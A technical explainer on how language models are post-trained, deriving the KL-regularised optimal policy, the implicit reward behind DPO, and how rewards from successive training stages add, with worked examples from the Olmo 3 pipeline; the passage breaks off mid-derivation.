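# Alignment as a Sequence of Constrained Optimisation Steps, and the Implicit Reward of Preference-Tuned Language Models

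## How a pretrained model becomes an assistant

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through several rounds of training before release. In the first and by far the longest round, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers train it to do so in a series of shorter rounds, called post-training, each starting from a model produced by an earlier round. Much of the practical work of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, happens during post-training.

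### A distribution over responses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end.

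The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the response y:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If the first token of a two-token response has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, so a language model is a policy whose actions are whole responses.

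### The stages, in one open pipeline

Few developers publish enough to follow a model from one training stage to the next. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. For its Olmo 3 models, it released the data, the code and a copy of the model from after every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The models have either 7 or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The "Think" models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the "Instruct" models answer directly. The 7-billion-parameter Think model went through the following training stages.

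| Stage | Training material | What the training signal is | Published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and its two extensions | 5.93 trillion tokens, then 100 billion, then 50 billion | the actual next token | Olmo-3-7B |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2.27 million worked examples | the next token of a model answer | Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT |
| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs of responses | which of the two is better | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO |
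| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | a score for the model's own response | Olmo-3-7B-Think |

**Pretraining** minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each next token in a huge body of text, here mostly web pages, academic papers and code. A shorter run on selected material follows, then one on long documents. The resulting "base" model has already been trained on some assistant-like text. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* lists 6% of the selected material as instructions and 8% as written-out reasoning. Base training takes most of the machine time. For the first release of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, it took about 47 of the 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took the other nine.

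**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but trains the network on prompts paired with good responses, called demonstrations. The network learns to give those responses a high probability. People wrote the demonstrations for early assistants. For Olmo 3 Think, other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of them, and the developers discarded code that failed its tests and answers that didn't follow the prompt's instructions.

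**Preference tuning** trains a model on comparisons between responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a person picks the better. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion parameters. They assumed that the large model usually does better and had no person compare the responses.

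One of the developers' experiments separates the effect of comparing responses from the effect of imitating the chosen ones. Further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Preference tuning on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses instead raised the average to 72.9. A model at that level no longer benefited from imitating the chosen responses, but it could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones. Models can also learn unwanted differences this way. Chosen responses tended to be longer, so for the Instruct models the developers capped the difference in length at 100 tokens in the conversational data to keep the models from simply learning to write longer responses.

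**Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** trains the model on responses it writes itself, scored by a program, instead of on fixed responses. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, code runs against test cases, and functions check whether a response obeys constraints in the prompt. General chat has no such test, so another language model grades those responses between 0 and 1. The algorithm samples eight responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and shifts probability towards the responses that scored above average.

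A training stage can raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 77.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 75.9 after preference tuning and 88.2 after reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, its scores after the same three stages were 57.6, 62.7 and 64.6.

The order of the training stages isn't fixed either. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside language models, lists the checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, with reinforcement learning before preference tuning and a further alignment stage at the end. One branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model because that gave better results than starting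 from the base. The table of releases in the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* model card shows only the base model above the Instruct checkpoint, but comparing those two would mix the effects of two rounds of fine-tuning.

### From comparisons to a reward

To train on preferences by reinforcement learning, one has to turn "this response is better than that one" into a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

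P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so about 73 judges in 100 would prefer the first. Equal rewards give an even split, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 in 100.

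The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1. No number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, or distinguish two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt.

An explicit reward model is a network that estimates r. As Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard recipe, developers often take the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs, with y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one:

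loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

For the same two responses, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the judge chose the one with reward 2. If the judge chose the other, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the resulting correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as large. When 73 judges in 100 choose the first response, the average loss is lowest if its reward is higher by about 1, the difference at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance of choosing it.

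In RLHF, developers then train the language model to increase this learned score. Without a constraint, this training would push the model towards any text the reward model overrates, including text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference model, π_ref. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same penalised objective but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 uses a variant of DPO that corrects for response length.

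### Measuring distance from the reference model

The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. From the trained policy to the reference model it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible responses. The divergence measures how much more probable each response has become, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the responses the trained model produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Machine-learning papers usually call this the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's responses.

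The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible outcomes, an answer and a refusal, and that the reference model produces each half the time. After training, the model answers with probability 0.999 and refuses with probability 0.001. With natural logarithms:

- reverse: 0.999 × log(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 × log(0.001/0.5) ≈ 0.69
- forward: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.999) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.001) ≈ 2.76

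If refusals vanish completely, the reverse divergence rises only to log 2, still about 0.69, while the forward divergence becomes infinite. If the roles are exchanged, so that the reference model answers 999 times in 1,000 and training produces a model that refuses half the time, the reverse divergence is 2.76 and the forward divergence is 0.69. The reverse divergence grows without limit as refusals in the reference model become rarer.

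A reverse KL penalty is fairly small when the policy drops a behaviour that was common in the reference model, and large when it adopts one that was very rare. Training under this penalty therefore mostly selects among behaviours the reference model already had. The penalty can still be large if the policy collapses onto a single response. It is then the negative logarithm of that response's probability under the reference model, which can be a hundred or more for a long response.

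The reverse direction is also easy to compute. Developers sample a response from the model in training, compute its log-probability under both models, multiply the difference by a constant β, and subtract the result from the reward. A small β allows the model in training to move further from the other model.

### One description for every stage

The same description can cover the whole pipeline if each stage after pretraining is treated as if it found the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the policy's reverse KL divergence from the model that the stage started with. The reward may be a learned score, the result of a test suite or something nobody wrote down, and each stage may have its own β. The output of one stage becomes the reference model for the next. On this view, a finished assistant is the pretrained distribution after several tilts, each towards responses that scored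 higher on that stage's reward. The exact solution of a single stage also relates the reward to the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so it may be possible to infer the reward by comparing the two models.

This is an abstraction over algorithms that differ a good deal. Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit reward or penalty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the reinforcement-learning methods back to a single objective, the expected reward, and sets DPO apart because DPO replaces that objective with one built from preference data. Even where a reward is explicit, the penalty may be missing. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL term from the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 to allow freer updates, so that term was not what kept the final model near its predecessor. The divergence from the reference model grew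 gradually over the run.

Anyone with two consecutive checkpoints, such as Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT and Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, can compute how much more likely the later one makes any given response. This raises two questions. What reward does the finished model reflect after several training stages have changed the same probabilities? And when can that reward be validly inferred from the models, given that training only approximated the process the mathematics describes?

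## One stage as reward maximisation under a KL constraint

Both questions depend on what a single stage does to a model's probabilities when training works perfectly. In that case, a short formula gives the best policy exactly from the reward and the reference model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the trained policy.

### A limit or a price

"Raise the reward but stay close to the reference model" has two mathematical forms. The constrained form sets a limit κ on the average KL divergence:

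maximise E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x,y)] subject to E_x[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))] ≤ κ

E_x means the average over prompts, and the second E means the average over the responses that the policy π writes. The limit κ is the KL budget. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The penalised form puts a price β on each nat instead:

maximise E_x[ E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

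Developers usually train with a KL penalty, but researchers often think in terms of a limit on KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much research on RLHF as a study of how to use a "KL budget". Both forms can appear in the same experiment. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, they set target divergences of 3, 6, 9 or 12 nats for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm) and values of β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO.

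The Lagrangian links the two forms. It moves the constraint into the objective and multiplies it by β:

L(π, β) = E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x,y)] − β ( E_x[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))] − κ )

The term βκ doesn't depend on the policy, so for a fixed β, maximising L is the penalised problem. The β that matches a given budget is the one at which the best policy uses exactly that budget. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove for RLHF that the penalised and constrained problems match in both directions. If a policy solves the penalised problem with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, it also solves the constrained problem with a budget of 0.08 nats, because any policy with more reward and no more divergence would also do better in the penalised problem. The opposite direction needs convexity. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so for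 every budget, some β gives the best policy. If the budget is more than the policy needs to reach the highest possible reward, that β is zero.

The budget above is a single average over all prompts, so it needs only one multiplier. The Lagrangian is also an average over prompts, so if the model can adjust its responses to each prompt independently, each prompt becomes a separate problem with the same β, though the KL divergence varies between prompts. *LACONIC* (2026), a method for shortening models' answers, likewise uses one average limit and one multiplier, but limits tokens rather than KL divergence, so olympiad problems can take more tokens than simple arithmetic.

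*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each prompt its own KL budget. The solution has the same form, but β then depends on the prompt.

### Solving for the best policy

Take one prompt x, and let μ be a second multiplier, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The function to maximise is

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + μ ( Σ_y π(y|x) − 1 )

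At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any single response makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to π(y|x) is zero:

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β + μ = 0

Rearranging and dividing by β gives

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y)/β + (μ − β)/β

Taking exponentials of both sides gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) × exp((μ − β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response. Since the probabilities must add up to one, it has to equal 1/Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of the other two factors over all responses:

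**π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)**

The solution is an exponential reweighting, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by the same steps. The solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave whenever β is positive, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes for a more general version of the problem.

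Rafailov and colleagues prove the result another way, which also shows how much a policy loses by missing the optimum. The formula for π\* implies that r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] equals β log Z(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π\*(y|x)]. Averaging over the responses of any policy π gives

reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Every other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π\*.

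### One prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A is helpful and safe, B is helpful but harmful, and C is a refusal. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A training stage rewards only helpfulness, so A and B each get a reward of log 4 (about 1.39) and C gets 0. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is 4 for A and B and 1 for C.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
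|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful and safe | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.235 |
| B, helpful and harmful | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.706 |
| C, refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.059 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 3.4 | 1 |

Helpful responses rise from 80% to 94% of the total, but most of the increase goes to B, the harmful one, because A and B have the same reward and B started out three times as common. The KL penalty is 0.941 × log(4/3.4) + 0.059 × log(1/3.4), or about 0.08 nats. Average reward rises from 1.11 to 1.30, and subtracting the KL penalty leaves 1.22, which is log 3.4, as the identity above implies.

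A policy that never refuses would get more reward than the optimal policy but score lower after the KL penalty. With probabilities 0.25, 0.75 and 0, it gets the maximum reward of 1.39. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.22 leaves 1.16, about 0.06 below the optimum.

The same rewards with different prices give a family of solutions:

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
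| no change allowed | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.706 | 0.059 | 0.08 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.738 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.0000002 | 0.22 | 1.39 |

Each row also gives the policy with the highest average reward when the KL divergence is limited to the value in the KL column. β is the rate at which average reward would rise if that limit were slightly higher, and this rate is greatest when the limit is small. Raising the limit above about 0.22 nats has no effect, because the policy already no longer refuses.

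A second prompt shows how using the same β for every prompt divides a limit on average KL divergence between them. Suppose its reference model gives equal probability to a good answer with reward log 4 and a poor one with reward 0. At β = 1, the good answer's probability rises to 0.8, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.19 nats. If the two prompts are equally common, their average divergence is 0.14 nats. If each prompt instead had its own limit of 0.14 nats, the first would need a β of about 0.63 and the second about 1.23, and the average reward over both would fall slightly, from 1.207 to 1.198. The average limit gives a higher reward because it allows more divergence on the second prompt, where an extra nat brings more reward.

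### Recovering the reward from the probabilities

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x,y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute up to the factor β. The second term is constant for each prompt. Computing it directly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for real text, but it cancels in any comparison between two responses to the same prompt.

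In the example, log(0.235/0.2) is 0.16 for A and log(0.706/0.6) is also 0.16 for B, while log(0.059/0.2) is −1.22 for C. The difference between A and C is 1.39, or log 4, which equals the difference in their rewards. The difference between A and B is zero, which correctly shows that the stage rewarded them equally, even though one is safe and the other harmful. The log ratios don't recover the rewards themselves, because each is lower than the reward by log Z, which is 1.22. A's reward was 1.39, for example, but its log ratio is 0.16.

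The scale of the reward is also unknown unless β is known. Dividing both the rewards and β by ten would produce exactly the same policy. The data determine r/β, up to a constant for each prompt. If each prompt had its own KL budget, β would vary between prompts, and reward differences on different prompts would no longer be on the same scale.

A policy trained close to the optimum can still have some implicit rewards that are badly wrong. Yang and colleagues show that a policy that stays within the KL budget and nearly achieves the best possible reward must be close to the optimal policy in KL divergence. But this divergence is an average over the responses the policy generates. The policy that never refuses is only 0.06 nats from the optimum, yet its implicit reward for C is minus infinity instead of −1.22. Rare responses barely affect the objective, so a good score on it guarantees little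 about their implicit rewards.

### How DPO trains without a reward model

DPO uses the inverted formula to skip a step. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the expression for r into both places in the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)):

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π\*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + β log Z(x) − β log[π\*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] − β log Z(x) )

The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that language models can compute. The policy π\* is still unknown, so DPO puts the model in training, π_θ, in its place. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected one y_l the loss is

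loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

This is the usual loss for an explicit reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2 on every pair. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The size of the update depends on σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), so updates are larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

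Suppose judges compare the three responses on helpfulness alone. With rewards of log 4 and 0, they prefer A to C with probability σ(1.39), or 80%. DPO with β = 1 then reaches its lowest loss when the odds of A against C are four times those in the reference model, the same result as before. The judges split evenly between A and B, so the loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards, which keeps the odds of B against A at three to one. When judges are indifferent between two responses, DPO preserves the reference model's ratio rather than moving them towards equal probability.

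The size of the change depends heavily on β. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarising forum posts. At the exact optimum, the same 80% preference would multiply the odds of A against C by 16 when β is 0.5 and by about a million when β is 0.1. Training runs usually stop well before the odds change that much.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that fitting a ratio of two models instead of a free-standing score doesn't restrict the rewards that DPO can learn, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Among all the reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), and it is the one for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example, its values are 0.16, 0.16 and −1.22.

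The cancellation works for any loss built on differences in reward, not just the one for binary preferences. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the difference in implicit reward between two responses to match the difference in their scores from an explicit reward model. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to any number of scored responses per prompt and recovers the reward divided by its temperature, again only up to a constant for each prompt.

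### The reference model as a prior

The formula for π\* has the same structure as Bayes' rule, in which a prior is multiplied by the strength of the evidence and rescaled to give a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. Training approximates that posterior because maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising the divergence from π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of actions.

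In the example, the evidence favours A over C by four to one, so prior odds of one to one become posterior odds of four to one. The evidence doesn't distinguish A from B, so their odds don't change. The penalty weight β determines how strong the evidence is. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the KL term does more than guard against bad reward models. Even with a perfect reward, maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the best response, or on those tied for best. The model would lose its variety and its ability to express uncertainty. With the KL penalty, the target distribution stays spread over many responses and keeps much of the original distribution.

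The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. One method is reinforcement learning, and another is to draw several responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. Yang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions about the model and the reward, the second method comes close to the constrained optimum for long responses if the number of draws is the exponential of the KL budget.

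In RLHF experiments at Anthropic, average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, an observation that Korbak and colleagues leave unexplained. The exponential formula predicts this pattern near the reference model. For a small divergence, the best possible gain in average reward is about s√(2 KL), where s is the standard deviation of the reward among the reference model's responses. At larger divergences, the formula doesn't predict this pattern in general. In the three-response example, reward stops rising once refusals are gone.

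**The best policy still depends on the reference model's odds.** For any two responses, the best policy's odds are the reference model's odds times exp(difference in reward/β). The worse response can therefore remain more likely even when the reward favours the better one. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With β = 1, the best policy still gives the left-leaning response about 77% of the time. The difference in reward would have to be log 9, or about 2.2, for the two responses to be equally likely.

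Wang and colleagues regard this inheritance as a defect. They propose training on an exaggerated reward, such as 3 for the neutral response and 0 for the other, which makes the neutral response the more common one, at about 69%. Korbak and colleagues value the same persistence because it keeps a model fluent and varied. The formula treats unwanted biases and useful habits the same way, so developers have to use the reward to distinguish them. But if they exaggerate the reward to overcome the prior, the ratio between the two models will recover the exaggerated reward rather than the user's actual values.

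**A finite reward never removes a response.** The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every response that the reference model could give remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a model trained with a KL penalty can't collapse onto a few responses. This guarantee is weak in practice, because at β = 0.1 the refusal in the example appears only about once in four million responses, and few tests would detect it. Removing it completely would require a reward of minus infinity, which is in effect a filter that multiplies the probabilities of forbidden responses by 0 and all others by 1 before renormalising.

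If the reference model gives a response a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward can make the tuned model produce it, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Language models ordinarily give every token a nonzero probability, so the practical obstacle is a very small probability.

### What the derivation assumes

The results above rest on six premises. The first five concern the formula for the best policy and its inversion, and the sixth concerns DPO.

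1. The penalty is the reverse KL divergence. Another penalty gives another formula. With the forward KL divergence, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an optimum of the form β π_ref(y|x)/(c − r(x,y)), where c is a constant for the prompt. In the three-response example with β = 1, that would give probabilities of about 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09. Reading the reward from the log-ratios would then put A ahead of C by 0.95 instead of the true 1.39.

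2. The reward of a response doesn't depend on the policy. The derivative above treats r(x,y) as a fixed number. If the score changes as the policy changes, an extra term appears. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a case in which constraints on individual preference pairs add a term divided by π(y|x), which acts like an additional reward that varies with the policy.

3. The model can represent any distribution over responses, separately for each prompt. A real network has a limited number of parameters and shares them between prompts, so π\* may be out of its reach. In experiments with very small models that choose each token from the previous one alone, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that strongly reward-driven training with a KL penalty ended further from the target distribution than other models of the same kind.

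4. Training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop early or limit the size of each update, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* doubts that the Bayesian result holds exactly when such measures take the place of an explicit penalty.

5. The reference model gives every response some probability. Otherwise the log-ratio is undefined for the missing responses, and the two models contain no information about their rewards.

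6. For DPO, the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences. DPO and RLHF can agree with each other even when this premise fails. Gölz and colleagues show that with matching values of β they lead to the same policy when judges have different tastes, because both fit the same single reward to the comparisons. The premise is what makes that fitted reward the one behind the judges' choices.

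## Several stages in a row and how their rewards add

A training pipeline repeats the exponential reweighting, with each stage taking the model before it as its reference. Write π_0 for the model at the start and π_i for the model after stage i, which has its own reward r_i and penalty strength β_i. If every stage reaches its optimum, the single-stage formula gives, in logarithms,

log π_i(y|x) = log π_{i−1}(y|x) + r_i(x,y)/β_i − log Z_i(x)

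The same formula expresses log π_{i−1} through log π_{i−2}, and so on back to π_0. Substituting each into the next gives

**log π_n(y|x) = log π_0(y|x) + r_1(x,y)/β_1 + … + r_n(x,y)/β_n + c(x)**

where c(x) collects the terms −log Z_i(x) and is the same for every response to the prompt. The final model is therefore the one that a single stage would produce from π_0 with the reward r_1/β_1 + … + r_n/β_n and a penalty strength of 1. This property is additivity.

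The ratio π_n/π_0 is trivially the product of the ratios between consecutive models, however well they were trained. The link to reward requires each stage to be optimal, because only then is each ratio exp(r_i/β_i) up to a constant.

### A safety stage after the helpfulness stage

In the three-response example, the helpfulness stage left probabilities of 0.235 for A (helpful and safe), 0.706 for B (helpful but harmful) and 0.059 for C (a refusal). A safety stage with β = 1 then gives B a reward of −log 12, about −2.48, and the other two a reward of 0. This multiplies B's probability by 1/12 before rescaling, so the ratio A : B : C changes from 4 : 12 : 1 to 4 : 1 : 1. The new probabilities are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

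| Response | Start | Helpfulness first | Then safety | Safety first | Then helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful and safe | 0.200 | 0.235 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| B, helpful and harmful | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| C, refusal | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.167 |

Swapping the stages changes the intermediate model a great deal but not the final one, because the two rewards are added. The model refuses 6% of the time after helpfulness training alone and 44% after safety training alone, but both routes end at 17%. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, call this a commutative law and base a method for safety constraints on it. In the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, each posterior serves as the next prior, and the order of fixed pieces of evidence doesn't affect the result.

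The safety stage nearly triples refusals, even though it gives A and C the same reward. It lowers B's probability, and A and C gain what B loses in proportion to the probabilities they already had, so their odds stay at four to one.

Comparing only the first and last models gives the combined reward. The log-ratios are 1.20 for A, −1.28 for B and −0.18 for C, which puts A ahead of B by log 12 and ahead of C by log 4. A single stage with the combined reward would have produced the same log-ratios, so an investigator can't tell from them that one stage taught the first preference and another the second. Separating the stages requires the checkpoint between them.

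### How much each stage counts

The sum weights each stage's reward by 1/β_i, so a late stage with a light penalty can outweigh an early one with a heavy penalty. Suppose a third stage rewards engaging answers and happens to give B 0.3 more than A. With β = 0.1, that adds 3 to the log-odds of B against A, more than the 2.48 that the safety stage subtracted. B goes from a quarter as likely as A to five times as likely, although the reward difference was only about an eighth of the safety stage's.

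Only the ratio of reward to β affects the policy, so which stage dominates depends on how the spreads of r_i/β_i compare, not on the values of β alone.

Repeating a stage with the same reward and the same β doubles the reward's weight, which is equivalent to halving β. Two helpfulness stages at β = 1 give probabilities of 0.246, 0.738 and 0.015, the same as one stage at β = 0.5. In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that two stages with the same reward reach the same optimum as one stage if their values of 1/β add up to the single stage's 1/β. They use this result to design a fine-tuning stage that does part of the optimisation and leaves the rest to reinforcement learning. Their proof requires the same reward in both stages, but real reinforcement learning uses a different one, and they describe the match with it as a correspondence in form.

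### Resetting the reference or keeping the first model

The rewards add only if each stage measures its penalty from the model the previous stage produced. Suppose the safety stage starts from the helpful model's parameters, but its penalty still measures the distance from π_0. The optimum is then π_0 exp(r_2/β_2), rescaled, which doesn't depend on the helpfulness reward. In the example, the final probabilities would be 0.444, 0.111 and 0.444, the same as without the helpfulness stage. A run that stopped early would keep some of the earlier training, but only because it hadn't reached the optimum. A developer who wants to keep π_0 as the reference throughout has to include both rewards, each with its weight, in the later stage's objective.

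Within a single run, developers have usually kept one reference model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that alignment almost always penalises distance from the initial fine-tuned model, whereas the original PPO stays close to the previous iterate. Some developers have instead updated the reference during training. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a very long reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The developers then copied a recent snapshot of the policy into the reference model and restarted the optimiser, usually when validation scores fell or stopped improving. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the reference on a fixed schedule so that the model can shorten its reasoning gradually without collapsing into very short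 answers.

NVIDIA trained its model in eight consecutive runs and changed the reward along the way. The third run added instruction-following tasks, and the fourth and fifth penalised responses that failed to stop. If each run between resets counts as a stage, the final model should reflect a sum of these rewards. But the formula can't describe the size of the changes. With NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would, at the optimum, multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by e^10,000. No run comes near that, so with β this small, the length of training and the size of the updates determine how far the model moves.

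For an unchanging reward, n rounds with reference resets at penalty strength β have the same optimum as one round with a fixed reference at β/n, but one can still work better than the other in practice. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resets improved RLHF on summarising forum posts. They attribute the gain to training ending in a flatter region of parameter space, where small changes to the parameters altered the expected reward less and the reward model was more accurate.

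Resets also remove any fixed limit on the total change, because every stage starts with a divergence of zero, however much the model has already changed. Ten helpfulness stages at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.1, which eliminates almost all refusals, though none of the ten has a divergence above 0.081 nats.

### Why the stages' KL divergences don't add

Log-ratios add from stage to stage, and a KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so it's tempting to add the divergences too. The averages are over different responses, however. Averaging over the responses of the final model π_2 gives

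KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) = KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) + Σ_y π_2(y|x) log[π_1(y|x)/π_0(y|x)]

The last term would be KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) if its weights were π_1 instead of π_2. Since log(π_1/π_0) equals r_1/β_1 minus log Z_1, the correction depends only on how the second stage changed the average of the first stage's reward:

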